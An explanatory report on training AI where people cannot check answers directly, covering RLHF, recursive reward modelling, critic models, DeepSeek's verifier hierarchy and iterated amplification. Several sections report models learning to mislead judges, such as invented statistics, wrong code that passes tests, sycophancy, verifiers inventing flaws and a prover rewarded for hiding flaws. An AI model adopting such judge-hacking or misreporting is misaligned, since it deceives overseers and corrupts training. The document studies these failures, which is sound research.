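# Training AI on questions people cannot check directly: recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification

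## Why training needs answers that people can check

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate as ways to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Each method uses AI models to turn a hard question into smaller judgments, or into explanations, that a person can still assess. The proposals address a weakness in the usual way of training chatbots, which treats people's approval of an output as success. Approval works as a measure only while the people who give it can tell a good output from a bad one.

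### From a person's choice to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would score an output. They then adjust the language model by trial and error, making a response more likely when the reward model scores it highly. The judge is the person whose verdict supplies the reward, or a weaker model used in that person's place.

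Training AI on human judgements is attractive because the judge only has to evaluate results. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Other researchers dispute this for some kinds of question. Where the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

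In the most widely used version, the reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The predicted chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. That problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their starting point:

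$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ is the model after it, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high reward.

The exponent can turn a mild preference among raters into a response the model gives almost every time. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the untrained model is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time. The reward gap that reproduces their preference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees in 60% of its responses, at $\beta = 5$ in 88%, and at $\beta = 10$ in 98%.

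Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. Some of these errors are only in the reward model, and a person who looked at the output would notice the problem at once. In judge hacking, the model exploits the human judge's own errors, so a second look by the same person may not help. All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, and *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical study of comparative feedback, does not assume such intent.

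The study considers a judge who can tell whether an answer is plausible but doesn't know the right one. A system rewarded only when the judge chooses its answer can then improve its chances by giving answers the judge already tends to accept.

Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken view to each, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses made agreement more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest.

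Researchers call this habit of affirming what users believe sycophancy, and human feedback is not its only source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, on three benchmarks. Most of it was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In that stage, these models learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the pipeline above.

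### When the judge cannot tell right from wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for judge hacking with human judges. They trained one small language model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its choices, and another to write programs that solve algorithmic problems. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

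Then 35 freelance readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
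| Stories, general chat reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Readers misjudged 58.5% of answers even with the story in front of them, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two options. Invented statistics and tidier arguments persuaded them. The trained programming model wrote tangled, incorrect code that still passed all the tests the students devised. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled people far less often.

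The study is now mainly of historical interest, because later work found serious faults in its set-up. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code. They found that the story task cut the passages so short that, by another language model's estimate, 86 to 88% of them no longer held enough information to settle the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. Under those conditions, the model being trained had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, so training could only push it towards answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with full stories, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

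The correction covers only one of the three settings and leaves out the human study. A further run cut the passages again but used the newer model and prompts, and the hacking still did not appear, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, since real judges often have no time to read a long source. On that reading, the experiment still offers some evidence about judges who lack the facts, but it is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong in this way.

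A judge can also lack facts because the outcome hasn't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that had the full table of product features, while the shopper knew only what the assistant reported. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell. A language model playing the shopper gave the ratings in training, so the researchers also tested the assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 at first, and 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their requirements. A second assistant, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, scored 3.69 and then 3.71.

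Hindsight corrects the training signal in this case because someone can find out, or plausibly simulate, whether the television has the right resolution. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the harder example of long-term economic decisions, which take years to prove good or bad. That is too long to wait during training, so someone has to judge the decision before its results are known.

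### Finding an answer, checking it, and checking an explanation

People can answer some questions themselves, and a model can learn to answer these by imitating them. For other questions, people cannot produce the answer but can recognise it when they see it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, which a person could not steer joint by joint but can easily judge. For a third kind of question, people cannot judge the answer alone but could judge it with a good explanation.

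A logic puzzle shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. The puzzle has 100 variables, each either yes or no, and a long list of rules that each involve three of them, such as "at least one of A, B and C must be yes" and "if A and B are both yes, D must be no". There are $2^{100}$ possible settings, about $10^{30}$. In the worst case, every known method for finding one that satisfies all the rules takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Checking a proposed setting is quick, since the judge only has to go down the list and see whether each rule holds.

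Now suppose the question is only whether the puzzle has a solution. If a model just answers "yes", the judge has nothing to check. If it also gives a setting that satisfies every rule, the judge can confirm the "yes" by checking the setting against the rules. The setting is a checkable explanation, which lets the judge tell a good answer from a bad one without being able to find a solution.

A "no" answer can be harder to check. Some unsolvable puzzles contain a short contradiction that a model could point to, but for others the obvious proof is a list of all $10^{30}$ failures. Most complexity theorists believe that no method of proof gives a short proof for every unsolvable puzzle, although nobody has proved this.

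Leike and colleagues recognised that their assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one fails for yes-or-no questions. They argued that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is true of the puzzle when the answer is "yes", but a "no" may have no explanation short enough to read.

Irving and colleagues make the same distinctions using two classes from complexity theory. They compare tasks a person can demonstrate to P, the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve. Tasks a person can judge correspond to NP, the class of problems where a fast algorithm can verify a "yes" answer given the right supporting evidence. In harder cases, an explanation has a flaw too subtle for the person judging it to notice, so that person needs help checking the explanation as well.

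### Three conditions for training on explanations

If the judge has to rely on explanations, the training signal is sound only under certain conditions. The list below is this report's own framing and does not come from any single paper.

1. A good answer has a checkable explanation.
2. Bad answers lack explanations that the judge finds equally convincing.
3. Training finds the good explanation.

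The disputed story experiment fails at the first condition. A model that had lost most of the story could seldom have given a sound explanation, and the reward model had no text to check explanations against. The shopping assistant fails the second condition. It could have described the products honestly, but a false claim about a television's resolution pleased the shopper just as much until the television arrived.

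The third condition is easy to overlook, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives evidence that a system can get the right answer without having the right reasons. The study trained reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two outputs. Some were rewarded only for the correct choice, and others also for reasons that matched human ones. Both kinds came to choose about equally well, but the reasons of the outcome-only models got worse during training and ended about 24% below the others on the study's measure. These models increasingly praised the winning output without comparing it to the losing one, and made vague claims that are hard to check. A judge who wants good explanations apparently has to reward them directly.

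Recursive reward modelling uses human feedback to train assistants on tasks people can evaluate, then uses those assistants to help people evaluate harder tasks, and repeats the process. This help should let people assess more explanations and see the flaws in bad ones. Training on their better-informed judgments steers the next model towards good explanations.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and passes them to copies of the current model. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The breakdown into parts serves as the explanation of the answer, and each step should be small enough to check and to make a bad answer hard to hide. Because the new model learns by imitating the result, it doesn't have to find persuasive arguments by trial and error.

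In debate, two models argue against each other, and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. This gives each model an incentive to make the best case for its own answer and find the flaw in its opponent's. The method relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, if one debater falsely says that a puzzle has no solution, its opponent can refute this by writing one down.

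## Recursive reward modelling: assistants that help people evaluate

Recursive reward modelling is RLHF in which a model from an earlier round of training helps the judge evaluate outputs. Leike and colleagues proposed it for outputs that are hard to evaluate directly because they are too technical (e.g. raw machine code), are too complex (e.g. a corporate network), or have effects that show up late (e.g. introducing a new gene into an ecosystem).

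### The procedure

Call the models $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on.

1. Developers train $A_1$ with ordinary human feedback, on a task that people can evaluate without help.
2. A new model, $A_2$, attempts a harder task, and people use $A_1$ while they evaluate its outputs.
3. A reward model learns to predict these assisted evaluations.
4. Reinforcement learning trains $A_2$ to score well on that reward model.
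5. $A_2$ then helps people evaluate $A_3$, and the cycle repeats, with $A_{k-1}$ helping to evaluate $A_k$.

Steps 2 to 4 should overlap. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct the reward model's errors as the agent finds them.

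The paper's example is a model that writes fantasy novels. A person has to read the whole book to judge one draft properly, so feedback for training is slow and expensive. To help, an assistant summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarises how the characters develop, and assesses how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs covers one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than the book itself. Most educated people could do them, so people can tell whether the assistant has done them well. To train the plot summariser, for instance, a person could read a few chapters and compare two summaries of them. The person judging the novel then scores it using the assistant's reports.

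The list of aspects has to be complete. If nobody checks whether the plot copies an existing book, training may push the novelist towards copying, because the reward doesn't penalize it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the list and another look for missing aspects.

### What has to be true for this to work

Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what people want accurately enough from their feedback. They also rely on the assumption from the previous section, that evaluating is often easier than producing. The recursion also requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. If judging a novel took an assistant as capable as the model that wrote it, people would find the assistant just as hard to train as the writer. The 2018 paper presents the approach as a research direction whose success is not guaranteed.

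Jan Leike, its first author, later defended the second assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This shows that reviewers apply similar standards, but not that their decisions are right, since two committees can both accept a bad paper.

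Leike also lists exceptions. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Outputs can also be designed to defeat the check. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would approve the training code. Leike concedes that the method won't scale indefinitely, but he wants it to scale far enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

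The 2018 paper uses logic to describe what each level adds. Ordinary reward modelling resembles a statement of the form

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

The model proposes an output $x$, and the person checks whether it is good, which is the condition $\varphi$. With one assistant the statement becomes

$$\exists x\; \forall y\; \varphi(x,y)$$

Now the model has to find a novel $x$ that the person still approves of, no matter which objection $y$ the assistant raises. Each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all", and mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with a finite number of these. "For all $y$" covers every possible objection, but in training the judge sees only the ones the assistant happens to find.

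### Critics for summaries and code

The simplest assistant is a critic, which writes objections to an output and leaves the judge to decide whether they hold. A critic helps if confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Two OpenAI studies tested this with human judges. The models they used are long out of date, but their methods for measuring the help are still useful.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One text was a story about a quiet king. The summary wrongly placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game. A reader who had skimmed the story could miss this error but quickly confirm it once told.

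The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for people working alone.

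Assisted readers might have listed more complaints only because they accepted bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Assisted readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for readers without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of complaints valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the extra criticism was mostly valid. Even with help, readers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task the researchers considered fairly easy for people.

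McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to computer code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into working code and described them, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where a bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

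On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique found a serious one in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference between these rates exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the results show that contractors had approved training answers with real faults.

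CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People working with the critic made fewer false claims than the critic alone, because they rejected some of its suggestions. McAleese and colleagues warned that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce others. A consistent new bias would be worse for training than scattered mistakes, because the reward model could learn it.

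Neither study used the assisted judgments to train a new model to summarise or write code. They tested the second step of the procedure, in which people evaluate with help, but not whether that help makes the next model better. McAleese and colleagues said they had assumed that it does, because a direct test was too expensive.

### Critiques of critiques

A critique of a long proof may itself be too hard for the judge to check, so the natural extension is to have someone criticise the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Wen and colleagues who ran the story experiment) tested whether each added level makes judging easier. At the first level, a critic compares two answers to a multiple-choice question and gives a verdict. At the second, another critic reads both answers and two first-level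 critiques before giving a verdict. Higher levels follow the same pattern.

The first experiment used only people, 32 graduates working on Chinese exam questions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering directly to 83% for critics and 91% for critics of critics. Much of this gain comes from having more people look at each question. Critics of critics outperformed a majority vote of first-level critics, which took about the same total effort, by 0 to 4 percentage points across five subjects, or at most two or three of the 64 questions in each subject.

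In the experiment closer to recursive reward modelling, people read answers and critiques written by a language model, on questions where the model did better than they did. People gave the final verdict in every case. The first column shows people answering alone, and each later column adds more help from the model, starting with its answers, then its critiques, then its critiques of those critiques.

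| Task and model | Model's first answers | People alone | With answers | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People did far better with the model's material than without it, and they beat its first answers in nearly every column. Most of the gain came from reading the answers. These results neither support nor refute the claim that judging gets steadily easier with depth. The last column is lower than the one before it in three rows out of four, but only by one, two and three questions out of 64.

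Wen, Lou and colleagues also had models do all the judging. In most cases the extra levels of critique barely improved on the first answers, so these models could not simply take over the judging. The models were small and had not been trained for the task.

### A verifier with a verifier of its own

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built several levels of evaluation into the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics model meant to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Rewarding correct final answers does not work for this, because many problems ask only for a proof.

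They began with a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was higher the closer it came to their score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The flaw in this reward is that a verifier can earn all of it by giving the right score with a made-up explanation. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false. A verifier that gives it 0 but objects to the fifth step, which is correct, still earns the full reward.

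So the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's written analyses. Mathematicians again supplied the training data, this time by scoring how accurate and well justified the analyses were. The verifier's reward became the product of its score reward and the meta-verifier's mark, so making up faults now lowered its reward. The average mark of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The marks are weak evidence on their own, because the meta-verifier that gave them had also supplied part of the reward.

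The verifier then supplied the reward for the prover, the model that writes the proofs. The researchers also had the prover assess its own work, because when asked to write and check a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 0.76 of the combined reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up 0.24. A correct proof that the prover rates as correct gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the prover identifies the faults and describes them well, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect.

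As the provers improved, their mistakes became harder to spot. The researchers first gave human experts a set of verifier analyses for each proof, so that they could review suspected faults instead of searching for them. This is recursive reward modelling much as the 2018 paper describes it. Then the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

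Human experts returned at the end to grade the proofs. They judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. This is good evidence that stacked evaluators can train a strong model in a field where the written work contains everything needed to find an error. Experts have no comparable standard to label against when the work is a novel or an economic policy.

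### Flaws that the assistant does not report

An assistant can help people only with the flaws it writes down. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much their models left out by comparing their ability to produce a good answer, recognise a flawed one and explain the flaw. The baseline was the average quality of a single answer. To test recognition, they had the model generate two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. To test explanation, they had the model criticise both answers and kept the one whose valid criticisms people considered less serious.

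If recognition picks better answers than explanation does, the model's ratings must reflect something that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, and it was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones. They also found one for logic puzzles like the one in the previous section, but explanation did better for addition and for questions about a reading passage. A gap can arise even when the model isn't hiding anything. For example, it might mark a summary down because the style resembles that of a careless writer in its training data, without having found a specific mistake.

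Leike found these results somewhat reassuring. He called the gap surprisingly small and reported that his team had struggled to find a clean case of it in toy tasks or in code, but he worried that it didn't shrink as models got larger. He proposes handling unexplained knowledge by rejecting any output that comes without evidence. If a program relies on a claim that nobody can support, the assistant can point this out, and people reject the program. This also discards good programs whose authors couldn't explain them.

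Training can even reward DeepSeek's prover for not reporting a flaw. If the prover writes a worthless proof and the verifier wrongly gives it full marks, then under the reward formula above the prover earns 1 for calling the proof perfect but only 0.76 for rating it 0, because that rating doesn't match the verifier's score. Honestly reporting a flaw raises the reward only when the verifier would have found the flaw too.

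The meta-verifier does not fix this, because it was built to catch false alarms. Its instructions, which Shao and colleagues printed in full, require it to accept an analysis that reports no errors even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the experts' scores and the repeated checks guard against missed errors.

### Errors that the assistant and the agent share

Leike and colleagues suggested that the models in the hierarchy might share parameters, or even be copies of one model in different roles. This saves money, and a critic with the same knowledge as the model that produced the work should be able to follow it. But the critic probably also shares any mistakes built into that model.

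Repeated checking helps only if the misses are independent. When DeepSeek's system searched for solutions to competition problems, it ran up to 64 checks on each proof. If each check independently has a 20% chance of catching an error, the chance that all 64 miss it is $0.8^{64}$, less than one in a million. But if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of error, all 64 checks will miss it. The prover started from the verifier's trained parameters, so the two may miss the same kinds of error, although the experts' grades suggest that such errors were rare on competition mathematics.

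Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a model two of its own answers to compare, on questions it often got wrong. When both answers were right, Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two models tested this way, reached the right verdict 98% of the time. When only one was right, it did so 56% of the time, little better than picking one at random. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer about 1% of the time, and further levels of critique didn't raise that figure much. Their experiment with human judges could not show how people cope with such cases, because the researchers had removed every question that the model always got wrong.

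### Errors that pass up the levels

When $A_1$ misses a type of flaw, people using it approve outputs with that flaw, the reward model learns to reward those outputs, and $A_2$ learns to produce more of them. $A_2$ then helps people evaluate $A_3$. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow or disappear from one assistant to the next.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $e_k$ be the error rate in evaluating $A_k$. Suppose each round adds new errors at a rate $\varepsilon$ and passes on the previous round's errors multiplied by a factor $c$:

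$$e_k = \varepsilon + c\,e_{k-1}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2% and the first round has only these new errors. If people and assistants correct half of the errors they inherit ($c = 0.5$), the error rate levels off at 4%. At $c = 1$, it reaches 20% after ten rounds. At $c = 1.2$, where training exploits inherited errors and makes them worse, it reaches 52% after ten rounds.

The studies above did not measure $c$. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep it low by using several different assistants and by training models to look for mistakes from earlier rounds. They argued that if errors stay bounded and each round preserves alignment, one could reason about the whole hierarchy as in a proof by induction, where the first case holds and each case guarantees the next. But at each level people leave more of the detailed evaluation to assistants, so they have fewer chances to notice that a step has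 failed. In DeepSeek's automatic labelling, any flawed proof that passed every check received full marks and went back into the verifier's training data as an example of a correct proof.

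## Iterated amplification: building hard answers from easier ones

In iterated amplification, people only have to split questions and combine the answers, whereas in recursive reward modelling they have to judge a whole output. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that one person cannot do well, such as setting economic policy.

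### The training loop

Call the person $H$ and the model in training $X$. The system they form when $H$ can consult several copies of $X$ is $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$.

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of $X$ answers the subquestion.
3. $H$ reads the answer and asks another subquestion. After a fixed number of these, $H$ writes an answer $A$ to the original question.
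4. Developers train $X$ to predict $A$ from $Q$ alone.
5. The loop starts again, with the improved $X$ answering the subquestions.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification, and step 4 is distillation. At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then use $X$'s answers to tackle slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns in turn. If training goes well, the amplified system stays slightly more capable than $X$, and $X$ keeps learning to match it.

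AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns in a similar way. It searches through possible moves, which makes it play better than its neural network would alone, and the network then learns to imitate the result of the search. But the rules of chess determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer and relies only on how $H$ splits questions and combines answers.

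Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. $H$ might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption to accept for a better service. Christiano and colleagues hope that $X$ learns these judgments along with the facts.

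The loop needs far more answers than a person could write, so the researchers train another model, $H'$, to imitate $H$. $H'$ learns which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the replies. $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ then produces the answers that $X$ learns from. This should take much less human data than teaching a model to answer whole questions. $H$ must keep supplying examples, though, because the replies change as $X$ improves, and $H'$ must learn how $H$ would respond to the new ones.

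### A person consulting copies of themselves

The loop is meant to approximate an imaginary system called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person has, say, an hour to answer a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves. Each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies, without limit. If everyone asks three subquestions and the tree goes down ten levels, 88,573 copies work on the question.

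Even a perfect approximation would be useful only if HCH gave good answers, and researchers disagree about whether it would. One argument in its favour is that a person who thinks about a problem for a century also works on one piece at a time. However, that person carries an understanding of the problem from each piece to the next, whereas a member of HCH knows only what someone has written down for them.

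Christiano and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a person coordinating several copies of $X$ can do better than one copy alone. The team can be very inefficient, since $X$ has something better to imitate even if ten copies do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and they don't compete with each other, because developers train each one only to answer the question it receives. But the assumption has to hold in every round, because $X$ stops improving once splitting questions among copies no longer helps.

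### Repeated squaring by hand

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. One concerns permutations, which are rules for shuffling a set of items. Take eight items and a permutation $\sigma$ that moves them in two cycles:

$$1\to3\to5\to2\to7\to1 \qquad\qquad 4\to6\to8\to4$$

Where does item 1 end up after 13 applications of the rule? $H$ can look up where a single application sends an item, but never sees the whole permutation. It splits the question by halving the number of applications:

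$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)) \qquad\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, $H$ asks $X$ where six applications send item 1 and gets 3. $H$ then asks where six applications send item 3 and gets 5. One lookup shows that the rule sends 5 to 2, so the final answer is 2. Counting confirms this, because 13 steps around a cycle of five are two full laps plus three steps, from 1 to 3 to 5 to 2.

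This only works if $X$ already knows sixth powers. $H$ can work out second and third powers from lookups alone, so $X$ learns those first. With $X$'s help, $H$ can then work out the powers from 4 to 7, and once $X$ has learned those, the powers from 8 to 15, and so on. The fifth stage reaches the 63rd power, the highest in the experiment.

Distillation makes this efficient. If $H$ followed every split down to single lookups, computing the 13th power would take 13 lookups, as many as applying the rule 13 times. With a trained $X$, it takes two questions and one lookup. The splits in the other tasks would also be slow to follow all the way down.

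| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does an item go after $k$ applications? | Apply half as many, twice | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the values of those two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Labels in a forest | Which label does this point's tree carry? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
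| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, ask how far remains, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard sums | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The "human" in these experiments was a short program that always split the question correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on the right answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than direct training, and used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to $H$ and no correct answers beyond the simple lookups.

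So a model can learn from a target built partly from its own answers without the training breaking down. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments could not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions into easier ones, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do.

### Splitting arguments and books

Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied the first of these gaps with human participants. It initially had people split up tasks, but by October 2019 it was having them split up the evaluation of an expert's work instead (Ought, 2019). It then tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can judge the whole argument (Ought, 2020).

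An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the rest of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

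People who saw the bare claim did no better than chance. With two layers of support, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. The researchers chose the passing mark and the rule for pooling the judges' ratings after seeing the data. Overall accuracy was 69% with the best settings, and 59% and 55% with two others they reported. Different judges' ratings of the same step varied widely.

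Some of the failures would probably remain with better judges. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning to insult people in their twenties. Details elsewhere in the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did. In other cases, a subclaim seemed to support the main claim but left out the crucial part. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

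In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the task of summarising a whole novel into smaller tasks for GPT-3, which could read only a few pages at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at single steps. A person took over 13 hours to read and summarise a novel, more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks took.

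The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries out of 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores. The model's average score was well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

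The whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries from any single step. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. People judging the next level up compared the new summary only with the summaries below it, not with the book, so they would have marked "proposal" as accurate.

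Wu and colleagues would have liked judges to consult the original text, but that would have complicated the task, and their models could not read enough of it at once. More training at the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on whole books, possibly because people agreed less about which summary was better when the material being summarized was confused.

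### How errors add up

Suppose a question splits into three, each of those splits into three, and so on for four levels. The tree contains $1+3+9+27+81=121$ questions. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that none does is

$$0.99^{121}\approx 0.30$$

A fifth level brings the total to 364 questions and lowers the chance of no errors to 2.6%. A 95% chance of no errors among 121 questions would require an error rate of about 0.04% at each step.

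An error somewhere in the tree doesn't always make the final answer wrong. One bad cost estimate may not change which transit design is better, and $H$ may notice a reply that makes no sense. The formula from the previous section, $e_k=\varepsilon+c\,e_{k-1}$, can also describe how errors carry up the tree, where $e_k$ is the error rate $k$ levels above the bottom and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of new errors at each level, here 1%. If any wrong reply makes the answer above it wrong, $c$ is about 3 while errors are rare, because each answer depends on three replies.

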